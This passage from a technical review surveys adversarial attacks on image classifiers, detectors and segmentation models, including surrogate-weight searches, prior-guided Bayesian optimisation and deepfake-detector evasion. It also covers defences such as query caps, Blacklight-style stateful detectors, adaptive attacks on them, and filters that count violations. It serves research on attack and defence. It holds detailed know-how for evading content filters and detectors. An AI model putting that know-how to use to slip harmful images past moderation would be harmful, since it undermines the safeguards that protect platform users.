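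Balancing beat the search on four of the five victims at a limit of 10, but not on DETR. When Cai, Tan and Asif replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR, which is related to DETR, and raised the limit to 20, the search alone reached 38.5% on DETR, balancing alone 26.5%, and the full attack 56.0%. Balancing may have done worse than the search because Deformable DETR dominated the unbalanced sum, so balancing took weight away from the surrogate most like the victim.

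Two older attacks served as comparisons. The first makes up to five attempts from a fixed list of plans that use the other objects in the scene as context, and it weights Faster R-CNN four times as heavily as YOLOv3. At a limit of 10, it succeeded 22.6% of the time on RetinaNet and 20.2% on DETR. Of the attacks tested, it comes closest to repeated tries without feedback, but it is not a clean control because balancing the two models would take a ratio of 60, not four. The second attack uses Faster R-CNN alone, estimates which of its plans is most likely to succeed, and sends only that one. At a limit of 20, it succeeded on RetinaNet 44.0% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the balanced pair's first image, so an attacker can evidently do some of the choosing offline.

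### Making stop signs disappear

The original BASES paper had already tested the attack on detectors. Cai and colleagues took 100 photographs of stop signs and tried to make three victim detectors miss the sign, which is easier than making them report a chosen object in its place. They allowed 50 queries and a perturbation limit of 16, and used the victim's confidence in the stop sign as the score. The table shows the success rate and average number of queries for each ensemble size.

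| Surrogates | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81%, 8.5 queries | 86%, 8.0 | 74%, 8.5 |
| 3 | 100%, 3.9 | 99%, 2.8 | 95%, 5.4 |
| 4 | 100%, 2.2 | 98%, 2.2 | 97%, 2.1 |
| 5 | 100%, 2.0 | 99%, 2.1 | 99%, 2.1 |

With two surrogates, the first image succeeded on RetinaNet only 27% of the time, so the later queries tripled the success rate. This is a much larger gain than in the ImageNet tests, and it came from a search with a single ratio to adjust. (The averages again leave out the failures. Counting them, the two-surrogate attack on RetinaNet took about 20 queries per success.)

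The two surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the same mismatched pair as in the 2023 study, and the attack began with equal weights. If their losses also differed greatly when the goal was to hide an object, the first image was weaker than it needed to be, and the search may have used some of its queries to correct an imbalance that the later formula removes without queries. The jump from 27% to 81% is therefore weak evidence that the best weights differ between victim models.

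The 2023 study repeated this kind of attack on another detector, ATSS, with five surrogates. Within ten queries, the attack reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 0.54 to 0.00. For two attacks that rely mainly on queries, the published mean average precision was 0.20 after 3,500 queries and 0.04 after 1,837.

### Segmentation: similar losses, larger gains

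The segmentation surrogates were all trained with cross-entropy and had losses in a similar range, so balancing made little difference. This makes segmentation a better test of the search by itself. Cai, Tan and Asif attacked two kinds of segmentation model, PSPNet and DeepLabV3, with a perturbation limit of 8 and up to 20 queries. Each came in two versions, with either ResNet-50 or the deeper ResNet-101 as the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the picture. All the surrogates used ResNet-50.

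The search added little to the untargeted attacks because the first image was already effective. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the victims' predicted regions overlapped the true ones by 77% to 79% before the attack, averaged over the categories. The first image from six surrogates cut this to between 3.6% and 4.9%, and 20 queries cut it to between 0.9% and 1.6%.

The targeted attacks selected the category covering the largest area, often road or building, and tried to change the label of that whole region to one the model gave a very low probability there. The table gives the percentage of the region's pixels that received the target label.

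| Victim and backbone | One surrogate, first image | Five surrogates, first image | Five surrogates, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 52.2% | 92.9% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 10.2% | 23.9% | 69.1% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 51.8% | 89.0% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 7.6% | 16.1% | 69.7% |

Here the later queries add 37 to 54 points, a larger gain than from adding four surrogates. In one street scene, the first image made the target model label 63% of the road as "building", and after 20 queries it labeled 99.98% that way.

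Extra gradient steps probably explain a good part of this. The first image, made using only the surrogate FCN, converted just 69.5% of the pixels on FCN itself, so the generator had stopped well before the attack on FCN converged. After 20 queries with FCN and one other surrogate, that figure rose to 84.6%, even though no choice of weights can give FCN more influence than it has alone. The most natural explanation is that the generator kept improving the same perturbation from one query to the next, which an attacker could do offline without querying the target. The lack of a control run with equal weights throughout matters more here than in the ImageNet tests because the gains are so large.

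These experiments also test how much a related surrogate helps, which the ImageNet tests did not settle. On Pascal VOC, Cai, Tan and Asif twice attacked victim models that had a ResNet-101 backbone, changing only the backbone of the six surrogates. Lower overlap means a stronger attack, and PSPNet's overlap was 78.5% before the attack.

| Surrogates' backbone | PSPNet (ResNet-101), first image | After 20 queries |
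|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.3% | 18.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 12.5% | 4.0% |

The first image from surrogates with the victim's backbone did more damage than the result of 20 queries using surrogates with the wrong one. The same pattern held for DeepLabV3. Guessing the backbone correctly therefore helps an attacker more than the whole search does, even though ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are similar.

Targeted attacks started out much weaker when the victim's backbone was less similar to the surrogates' backbones. Against a PSPNet built on MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, the first image from five surrogates converted 7.8% of the pixels, and 20 queries raised this to 30.2%. With a ResNeSt backbone, the figure rose from 8.3% to 60.4%. Queries can therefore help a great deal even when plain transfer almost fails, but the result depends heavily on the victim.

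A single image can also attack both detectors and segmentation models. Images made only on detectors hardly affected segmentation models, and vice versa. With an ensemble of two detectors and two segmentation models, one perturbation with a limit of 10 reached 60% to 70% on both a detector and a segmentation victim. Raising the limit to 20 brought both above 80%.

### Letting the answers decide how far to trust a surrogate

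All these searches adjust only the surrogates' relative weights, so the attacker still relies on the surrogates even when none of them resembles the victim closely enough to be useful. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) proposed prior-guided Bayesian optimisation (P-BO), which can stop relying on its surrogate altogether. P-BO searches over the images themselves rather than surrogate weights.

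Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of an unknown function using few measurements. Here the function is an attack score that rises as the victim gets closer to failing. The attacker keeps a statistical model that predicts the score of any image within the perturbation limit and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The attacker next queries the image whose predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest, then uses the result to update the predictions for similar images.

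Earlier attacks of this type started by predicting a score of zero for every image. P-BO starts from the surrogate's score and corrects it using the victim's outputs. Suppose the surrogate gives the first image a score of 3.0 and the victim gives it 1.0, so the surrogate's score is 2.0 too high. The surrogate gives a second image a score of 4.0. If the two images have a similarity of 0.5 under the statistical model, the attacker applies half the correction and predicts that the victim's score for the second image will be 4.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.0.

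This helps only if the surrogate resembles the victim. Cheng, Miao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the search can fall short of the best image, and the limit is proportional to the size of the difference between the victim's score function f and the surrogate's f′. For two unrelated functions of equal size, that difference is about 1.4 times as large as f itself, so the guarantee would be better without the surrogate. They therefore multiply f′ by an adjustable coefficient λ. With the best λ, the difference has size

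$$\|f - \lambda f'\| = \|f\|\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

where c is the cosine similarity of the two functions as wholes. When c is 0, the best λ is 0, and the attack becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation. When c is 0.1, the guarantee improves by only 0.5%, and when it is 0.8, by 40%. Because c compares the functions across all images, the nearly perpendicular gradients that earlier researchers measured at single images do not show that it must be small.

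On CIFAR-10, P-BO succeeded on every image with fewer than 20 queries on average. Cheng, Miao and colleagues also report that it needed fewer queries and succeeded more often than earlier attacks on ImageNet classifiers and large vision-language models. The latter answer questions about pictures, and other attackers have targeted them by transfer alone. P-BO's query counts can't be fairly compared with the two or three queries BASES needed on ImageNet, because the victim models, images and surrogates all differ.

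Another option is to change the surrogate itself. MCG, one of the attacks that *BlackboxBench* covers, adapts a perturbation generator to the current image, then fine-tunes the surrogate to imitate the victim, using both past attacks and the current one. It passes the adapted generator to an existing attack method and uses the resulting images to refine the surrogate further. MCG therefore uses the victim's answers to adjust a whole network's parameters instead of a few ensemble weights. Retraining had made Suya and colleagues' attack worse on CIFAR10, but MCG's surrogate has an easier task because, like Ma and colleagues' Simulator, it mainly needs to be accurate near the image under attack.

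### Mixing finished perturbations, with and without feedback

An attacker can also apply weights to the perturbations after computing them on the surrogates. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) attacks deepfake detectors, which classify a picture as real or fake. Three attack methods each produce a perturbation on the surrogates. One spreads changes over the whole picture, another alters a few pixels, and the third warps the picture slightly. Language models adjust the methods' settings, and the attacker adds the three perturbations together using weights that sum to 1.

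To choose the weights, the attack makes random changes to them and keeps those that improve a score:

$$S(w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{victim}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{surrogates}} - \text{penalty for visible damage}$$

Each p is a model's confidence that the fake picture is real, averaged over the surrogates in the second term. The first term uses the victim's feedback, much as BASES does, but *ARMOR* allows up to 10,000 queries per image, compared with 50 in BASES. *ARMOR* also describes an attacker with no access to the victim, which is inconsistent with using these queries.

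Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the victim's term in *ARMOR++*, which mixes perturbations from five methods, sets the weights using only three surrogates, and sends the victim only the finished image. It fooled a vision transformer on 44.3% of 713 fake pictures, compared with 39.6% for ARMOR. They ran ARMOR without the victim's term too, so the comparison doesn't show whether feedback helps. The difference reflects the added methods, the third surrogate and other changes.

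The original ARMOR paper, which includes the victim's term in the score, also reports 39.6%, but this match is no better as evidence. The two papers' success rates for nine other attacks on the same victim agree to three decimal places, although Korgialas and colleagues describe a larger surrogate ensemble and a lower cap on evaluations for those attacks. New measurements would rarely agree so closely, so some of the figures may come from the earlier paper. Both papers report 0.3% for P-BO on this victim, but that isn't evidence about its ability to use feedback either, because in *ARMOR++* P-BO had to use its queries on the surrogates.

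Weights chosen without feedback from the victim seemed to matter in this system. When Korgialas and colleagues replaced them with a plain average of the five perturbations, success fell from 44.3% to 10.4%, though that run also used fixed settings for the individual methods. For classifiers, by contrast, the two attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark that adapt surrogate weights without feedback did about as well as equal weights. Averaging finished perturbations can shrink them. If one method moves a pixel by 8 and the other four leave it unchanged, the average moves it by only 1.6, whereas a gradient step on averaged losses always moves a pixel by the full step. Running ARMOR on the same pictures with λ at zero and then above zero, and changing nothing else, would show what feedback from the victim adds.

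## Limiting queries and detecting similar ones, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who learns from a model's answers needs continued access to the model. Without changing the model or its answers, the owner can cap the number of queries per account, charge for each query, or use a stateful detector, which stores past queries and flags new ones that closely resemble them. The case for these defences depended on attackers needing thousands of queries, most of them near-copies of one photograph. An attack that needs only two or three queries weakens all three defences, but to different degrees.

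### Caps and prices

According to *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), Google's Cloud Vision service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019 and charged US$1.50 per thousand. The table applies this limit and price to the 2018 attacks by Ilyas and colleagues and to BASES on VGG-19. The BASES count includes queries from failed attacks.

| Attack | Queries per adversarial image | Time at the rate limit | Price |
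|---|---|---|---|
| Noise averaging, labels only | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $4,050 |
| Noise averaging, all scores | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $17 |
| BASES, all scores | 5.1 | under a second | under 1 cent |

Even the label-only attack took only a day longer under the rate limit, so the limit probably exists to protect the servers. It has no effect on a BASES attacker, because generating each image already takes about 18 seconds.

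The price did matter against label-only attacks. To make BASES as expensive as the 2018 attack with full scores, the service would have to charge about $3.40 per query, and an honest customer with a thousand photographs would then pay $3,400 instead of $1.50. Cai and colleagues also attacked Cloud Vision itself, with a perturbation limit of 12. They changed the top label of 91 of 100 photographs using 2.9 queries on average, which would cost less than half a cent per image at the 2019 price.

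### What remains after k queries

Let S(k) be the share of photographs on which an attack succeeds within k queries. If a defence lets the attacker have k answers about a photograph and then stops the attack, then

$$\text{success rate under the defence} \;\ge\; S(k)$$

An attacker who knows about the limit can raise the rate above S(k) by preparing for it, for example by using more computing time on the first image. For an attack with a budget of K queries, the defence can lower the rate by at most S(K) − S(k).

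S(1) is the first-query success rate. The table gives S(k) for the targeted BASES attacks of 2022. The rows for 3 and 10 queries are estimates that assume every query after the first has the same chance of success.

| Answers allowed per photograph | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 75.5% |
| 3 | about 70% | about 88% |
| 10 | about 91% | about 98% |
| 50 | 95.9% | 99.4% |

Stopping the attack after ten queries would therefore achieve almost nothing. Even if a defence always stopped it after one query, the attack would still succeed on more than half of the photographs. Such a defence would help more where transfer is weak. In the stop-sign attack on RetinaNet with two surrogates, for example, it would have kept the success rate at 27% instead of 81%.

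These figures describe an attacker who has to succeed on particular photographs. An attacker who can choose among many photographs does better to send just one query about each, as in the first phase of Suya and colleagues' 2019 attack. Suppose an account may send 100 queries a day:

| Adversarial images per day | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Full search on each photograph | about 20 | about 48 |
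| One query per photograph | about 54 | about 75 |

The daily cap limits only how fast this attacker can work, and a second account doubles that speed. Sending the most promising candidates first might further increase the number of successful attacks per day.

Many attackers probably fall between these two cases, because they care about what a picture shows, not the exact photograph. Someone who wants to get a picture of a particular object past a classifier can photograph the object again. If each photograph independently has a 54% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 90%.

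### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A per-account query cap does not distinguish between a thousand different photographs and a thousand near-copies of one. To limit queries about a single photograph, the service has to recognise the near-copies.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector of similar queries for CIFAR-10. It stores each account's queries for a limited time. A neural network, the similarity encoder, turns every picture into 256 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to pictures that look alike. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if they arrived in random order.

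The attacks were targeted and label-only, with a perturbation limit of about 13. NES took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture of the target class and moves towards the original photograph, took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks averaged one detection every 51 queries. This is the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 stored queries for comparison and clears its record after each detection.

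An attacker would therefore have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts for one image. The researchers also tried disguising the queries to look less alike. Their best disguised attack succeeded on 76% of images but still triggered 97 detections on average. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, an attacker who avoided each detection by waiting for the stored queries to expire would need more than a year. Storage would cost the service at most 14 cents per user per month.

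The detector doesn't protect against short attacks such as BASES, which uses at most 50 queries per photograph. An attacker could finish a search from a new account before the detector could flag anything. Chen, Carlini and Wagner could have used fewer neighbours, but they would then have had to lower the distance threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, which would have let disguised queries through more easily.

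In one of their attacks, they queried the target model at scattered points around a photograph, trained a small surrogate on the outputs, and attacked that surrogate. This attack succeeded only 14% of the time, and only when untargeted, but it triggered about half as many detections per query as the undisguised attacks. They wrote that information from surrogates might make query attacks harder to detect, and acknowledged that their detector cannot detect pure transfer attacks.

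### Blacklight: fingerprints across all accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that an attacker can open as many accounts as they like. Their detector, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, therefore compares each query with those from every account, and a single close match is enough to flag it. It handles a query as follows:

1. Round every pixel value in steps of 50, so that most small changes disappear.
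2. Lay the values out in one long row and take every run of 50 neighbouring values (20 for small pictures).
3. Convert each run into a hash, a code that is always the same for the same run but completely different if even one value differs. A secret number enters the calculation, so outsiders cannot compute the hashes themselves.
4. Keep the 50 numerically highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
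5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of these hashes with any stored fingerprint.

In the three-pixel picture from the start of this report, one attack step changed the values from 100, 150 and 200 to 108, 142 and 200. Rounding down to multiples of 50 leaves the original values unchanged and turns the altered ones into 100, 100 and 200. This removes the change to the first pixel but increases the change to the second from 8 to 50, so every run that contains the second pixel now has a different hash. Two near-copies still match if enough of their runs are unaffected by such changes.

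Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on 50 ImageNet photographs with five attacks, including ECO, which searches over blocks of pixels without estimating gradients, and HopSkipJump, a faster variant of the Boundary Attack.

| Attack | Median queries to finish | Queries before the first flag | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, all scores | 10,213 | 3 | 97.6% |
| NES, labels only | most unfinished at 100,000 | 6 | 95.2% |
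| Boundary Attack | 69,509 | 48 | 94.9% |
| ECO | 3,066 | 2 | 99.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 7 | 98.3% |

When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack finished within 100,000 queries. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Blacklight's false-alarm rate was below 0.1% at the standard setting of 25 matches. Lowering the setting to 15 caught more attacks that used large perturbations but raised the false-alarm rate to 0.74%. On a service with a million legitimate queries a day, that would increase wrongful rejections from fewer than 1,000 to 7,400. Both rates come from collections of separate photographs. A fixed camera that sends nearly identical frames all day, or a customer who uploads the same picture twice, would trigger far more alarms.

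### Would Blacklight flag the second image of a weight search?

All the images in a BASES attack differ from the same photograph by at most 16 units per pixel value, so they look the same to a person. Li and colleagues' central argument seems to apply here too, because an attacker who must stay close to one photograph has to send similar pictures. The 16-unit limit is only slightly above the 13 units in their main tests, and Blacklight still detected every attack on CIFAR-10 when they doubled the 13-unit limit.

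Blacklight compares exact runs of rounded pixel values, not what the images show. Two BASES images can differ by up to 32 units at a pixel, enough to change many rounded values. A match seems likely if the generator starts each image from the original photograph, and less certain if it adds ten gradient steps to the previous perturbation. Cai and colleagues don't specify which it does.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing Blacklight against an attack like BASES when they simulated an attacker who knows the victim's exact gradient at every query. On CIFAR-10, this attacker used projected gradient steps and needed only 3.1 queries on average, about as many as BASES. Blacklight detected 81% of the attempts. Some of the missed 19% may have ended before Blacklight had two similar images to compare. The result is encouraging for defenders, but successive images in this simulation were only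 one gradient step apart, which probably makes them easier to match than two BASES images.

In another simulation, they thinned recorded attacks to ten queries each. Blacklight detected between 91% and 100% of the score-based NES, ECO and HopSkipJump attacks, 48% of the Boundary attacks and 31% of the label-only NES attacks. A short attack is therefore not always hard to detect, and the result depends heavily on how the attacker spaces the queries. Neither these experiments nor those of Chen, Carlini and Wagner include a weight search. Running recorded BASES queries through the detector would be a simple way to test one.

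Even a detector that always flagged the second image could catch only attacks whose first image failed. When the first image succeeds, the attacker stops, so there is no similar pair to detect. S(1), the success rate with one query, would therefore stay the same.

Blacklight's daily reset also helps short attacks more than long ones. To save storage, Li and colleagues suggest deleting the fingerprints about once a day. They found that if an attacker paused after each rejection and resumed after the next reset, the fastest of their five attacks would need 1,092 resets, or about three years. If a weight search got one answer per photograph per day, the successful attacks on VGG-19 would take three days on average. By the equal-chance estimate, the success rate would reach about 86% within a week, and the attacker could work on many photographs in parallel.

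One remedy would be to keep the fingerprints for longer, which would take little storage. A million fingerprints take about 2 GB, so a service with a million queries a day could store a year's worth in about 730 GB. However, the service would have to change the secret number less often, and honest queries would be more likely to match an old fingerprint by accident.

A detector that compares visual content, as the 2019 encoder did, should be less sensitive to the exact pattern of the perturbation, and could flag a query after a single match instead of 50. But it would also match different photographs of the same scene from honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of image-comparison methods, and examined how the trade-off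 between detection and false alarms affects an attack's progress.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Blacklight's results held up against attackers who added noise to their queries or rotated and shifted them. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) made the attacks adaptive in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. When the service rejects a query, their attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one and adjusts later queries so that more of them get through. The detector ran throughout, including while the attacker was learning about it.

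On each of three image datasets, with 100 pictures per dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against Blacklight, and the same was true against PIHA, another detector based on image fingerprints. On ImageNet, the standard NES attack never got past Blacklight, but the adapted version always did, using 10,551 queries on average. An adapted Square Attack needed 173 queries and succeeded 84% of the time. At typical prices, the detectors raised the cost of an adversarial image by between less than $1 and about $18.

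Adjusting the detectors did not help much. A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together limited one of the six attacks to a 63% success rate, but the adapted Square Attack reached 95%.

Feng and colleagues did not consider transfer attacks, which they regard as a separate problem with its own defences, but two of their results show how detectors perform against shorter attacks. Against PIHA, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 23% to 29% of pictures after about three queries, without adaptation or surrogates. They attribute this to its speed, since it often finishes before sending anything the detector recognises. Against the 2019 detector, the same attack succeeded 98% of the time with 67 queries spread over two accounts.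 Chen, Carlini and Wagner had counted at least 288 detections for their undisguised attacks, but those were targeted and received only labels, which makes them much harder to carry out.

So in practice, a detector can at best hold an attacker to S(1), and an adaptive attacker may do considerably better. A weight search needs to adapt less than the attacks Feng and colleagues tested, because it has to get only a few queries past the detector.

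Researchers have since tried to repair the detectors. *AdvQDet* (2024) argues that existing ones trade detection against false alarms poorly, and tunes the network that compares the images using a method called adversarial contrastive prompt tuning. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) uses the victim's scores over time as well as the comparison of images. In its experiments, Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack still produced adversarial images, but only with a substantial amount of noise, which the paper argues defeats the purpose of such an attack. This is some evidence of progress, but Feng and colleagues designed their attack before this detector existed, so a convincing test would need an attack built against it.

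In the comparison in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight, published in 2020, still detected every run of all but one of the rival attacks, and 95% of the runs of the remaining one. A randomised version of the paper's own attack, designed to make its queries less similar to one another, avoided detection.

Another approach is to examine how queries change from one to the next. *Mind the gap*, a 2025 detector cited in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), analyses these "query updates". This analysis suits attacks that take thousands of small steps. A BASES attack on DenseNet-121 averages only 1.8 queries, which leaves less than one update to examine on average. The detector needs at least two queries to measure any change, so it cannot affect S(1) either.

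### When some queries cost more than others

So far every query has counted the same. That is reasonable for a service that sells image labels, but not for a filter that blocks harmful images, because each unsuccessful query is an attempt to upload forbidden content, and enough of them will get the account suspended.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, built this difference into the attacker's cost:

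$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here Q_total is the total number of queries and c₀ is the basic cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the classifier itself labels as harmful, and c_flagged is the additional cost of each of those. These queries are called "violations" below, because the label does not depend on similarity to earlier queries. Facebook's published rules restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photographs in a single album. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from such rules that a violation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

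In their ImageNet tests of label-only attacks, between 50% and 84% of the queries were violations. They redesigned several attacks to approach the classifier's boundary from the harmless side, which takes more queries but causes fewer violations. They then tested the original and redesigned versions of one attack, RayS, on a commercial detector of sexual images with 200 pictures, and counted the queries needed to reach a set, noticeable level of perturbation.

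| | Original RayS | Redesigned RayS |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 225 | 311 |
| Violations | 172 | 79 |
| Cost, if a violation costs 1,000 queries | 172,225 | 79,311 |
| Accounts, at seven violations each | 25 | 12 |

The original attack is better by more than a quarter when measured by number of queries, but the redesigned attack is better by a factor of two when measured by cost.

Debenedetti and colleagues call transfer attacks "perfectly stealthy" because preparing the image requires no harmful queries to the victim. The attacker still has to upload the image eventually, and a failed upload is a violation. If an attacker sends one image per photograph, each with a chance p of passing the filter, an average of 7p/(1 − p) images pass before the seventh violation. That is about eight images at p = 54%, fewer than two at 20%, and about one for every three accounts at 5%. The 54% comes from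 targeted attacks on a classifier with 1,000 labels, so it only illustrates what might happen with a filter.

A weight search looks much less attractive under the same accounting. In the VGG-19 experiment, trying a new photograph after each failure would take 0.85 violations per success. Continuing to search on the failed photographs would take about eight per additional success, because every further failed image counts and the photographs that never succeed use up the whole budget. A BASES attacker facing a filter would therefore usually do better to move on after the first failure, unless the attack requires that particular photograph. The filter's owner gains most by making first images fail more often. If only 5% of them succeeded, each success would take 19 violations, enough to restrict two accounts.

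## Withholding or altering the victim's answers, 2018 to 2026

A service can also control what each answer contains. In a weight search, the attacker needs the label to see whether an image has fooled the model, and needs the scores only to choose between two failed images. The service can drop or distort the scores without changing the labels. It can't withhold or distort the labels to hide a successful attack, because honest customers need them too.

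By the earlier estimate, an attacker who has no usable scores and picks either of the two images with equal probability would still succeed on at least about 77% of photographs against VGG-19 and 92% against DenseNet-121. A defence that leaves the labels unchanged can't reduce a well-informed attacker's success below those rates.

### Rounded scores and short lists

Rounding affects the search only when it makes two losses look equal. In a test by Cai and colleagues on 100 photographs, the average probability of the target label before the attack was about nine in a million. Suppose one failed attack image raises it to 0.1% and another to 0.4%. The second is closer to success, but a service that rounds to whole percentages returns zero for both, so the attacker has to guess which is better. Once the target label's probability reaches a few per cent, rounding hides much less.

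A service can also return only the top few labels. Two labels are enough to compute the margin for an untargeted attack, but in a targeted attack the target label may be missing. If the label appears in the list for only one of the two images, the attacker keeps that image. If it appears in neither list, the attacker must again choose between the images at random.

The 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues started from a picture of the target class so that the target label would be on the list of labels the victim returned. Starting from such a picture is less necessary in a weight search, because the surrogates' gradients push the image towards the target before the first query.

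The Cloud Vision attack by Cai and colleagues comes closest to a test of short label lists. The service usually returned ten labels, and the attackers did not know most of the vocabulary it drew from. But they counted any change in the top label as success, so the scores of unlisted labels hardly mattered. They report no targeted weight search with rounded scores or shortened score lists.

### Replaying a stored search

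Cai and colleagues also tested a targeted attack that needs no scores from the victim. The attacker first runs a weight search against a local stand-in, VGG-19, using the usual 20 surrogates. The search continues even after an image fools VGG-19, and the attacker stores the perturbation from every round. The attacker then sends the resulting images to the real victim in order, until the victim assigns one the target label or the list runs out.

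The attack compares images using only VGG-19's scores, which require no queries to the victim because the attacker has a copy of VGG-19. The attacker uses the victim's label only to decide when to stop, so rounding, noise or misleading values in the victim's scores can't affect this attack.

On 100 photographs, the attack succeeded almost every time against five convolutional victims (MobileNet-V2, ResNet-34, ConvNeXt-Base, EfficientNet-B2 and RegNet-x-8). Against ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, the first image succeeded on 18% of photographs and the whole list on 63%. With so few photographs, the true success rate for the whole list could be from about 53% to 72%.

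All six victims had at least one related model among the surrogates. For ViT-L-16 this was the smaller ViT-B-16, but it was the only transformer among the 20 surrogates and started with 5% of the weight. An attacker who suspected that the victim was a transformer could add more transformers to the ensemble or give ViT-B-16 a larger initial weight.

Against a transformer, the later images succeeded on more than half of the photographs where the first had failed, although there is no obvious reason why weights tuned to VGG-19 should suit a transformer. This fits the view that much of the benefit of a weight search comes from trying different images or from extra gradient steps, rather than from finding the right weights for the victim. A list made with random weights would have been a useful comparison.

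The experiment also doesn't show how much hiding the scores protects ViT-L-16, because there is no matching result for an attack that uses them. Hiding the scores would make no difference if a score-based search also reached about 63%, but would protect about a third of the photographs if that search reached 95%.

### Label-only attacks guided by surrogates

When the stored list runs out, an attacker can still learn from the target's labels alone. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) use a pre-trained surrogate to guide a label-only search. They report about five times the success rate of the attacks they compared it with, especially at budgets of 100 and 250 queries.

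Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain more fully how surrogates help in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. Their attacker picks a direction from the original photograph and uses binary search to find the distance at which the label changes. The attacker wants the direction with the shortest such distance. To test a slightly tilted direction, the attacker sends one image at the current distance along it. If that image gets the wrong label, the tilt has shortened the distance.

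The attacker tests the surrogates' gradients in this way, along with random directions, and combines the results into a gradient estimate. In the simpler version, each direction gets an equal vote. For a picture with 268,203 pixel values, 50 random directions give an expected cosine of about 0.011 with the true gradient, according to their formula. (With full scores it would be about 0.014, so the labels lose surprisingly little once the attacker has found the boundary.)

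Replacing one random direction with a surrogate gradient whose cosine is 0.1 raises the expected value to only about 0.025, because the other 49 votes outweigh most of the surrogate's contribution. Their second version, Prior-OPT, therefore weights each surrogate's gradient by its measured usefulness, which takes slightly more queries. It works like a label-only version of the weight search, except that it applies the weights directly to gradients and still searches in pixel space. Ma and colleagues report better query efficiency than 11 other methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

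### Noise and the choice between two images

A service can also make its scores unreliable instead of removing them. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add new random noise to each image before the model classifies it. The scores of two nearly identical images then differ partly by chance, so the attacker may keep the less effective image.

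Suppose the true losses of the two images differ by Δ, and the noise changes each reported loss by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The chance of choosing the wrong image is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Loss gap Δ | 0 | 0.5σ | σ | 2σ | 3σ |
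|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the wrong choice | 50% | 36% | 24% | 8% | 2% |

In the worked example of a weight search, the first two images to compare had losses of 1.45 and 0.90. With σ = 0.5, the attacker would choose the worse image 22% of the time. The next two had losses of 1.05 and 0.95, so the error rate would rise to 44%, but each error would increase the loss by only 0.10. Errors are most likely when the losses are close, which is also when they matter least. On average, the noise increases the loss from a single choice by at most about 0.24σ.

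The attacker can also send each image several times and average the answers. Averaging four answers per image reduces the noise from σ to σ/2, so the error rate at a gap of σ falls from 24% to 8%. Each round then takes eight queries instead of two.

No published figures give the gaps in a real weight search, but they can be roughly estimated. Qin and colleagues used noise of about 5 units per pixel value on ImageNet. The earlier estimate for the first gradient step implies that the images produced by raising and lowering one weight should differ by 9.6 units at about 2,000 of 150,528 pixel values, a Euclidean distance of about 430 units. If the loss is roughly linear over this distance, Δ/σ is 430 times the cosine between this difference and the victim's gradient, divided by 5. A cosine of 0.02 gives a wrong choice about 12% of the time. A cosine no better than chance gives about 44%, but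 the scores would then be of little use even without the noise. Later gradient steps probably enlarge the gap.

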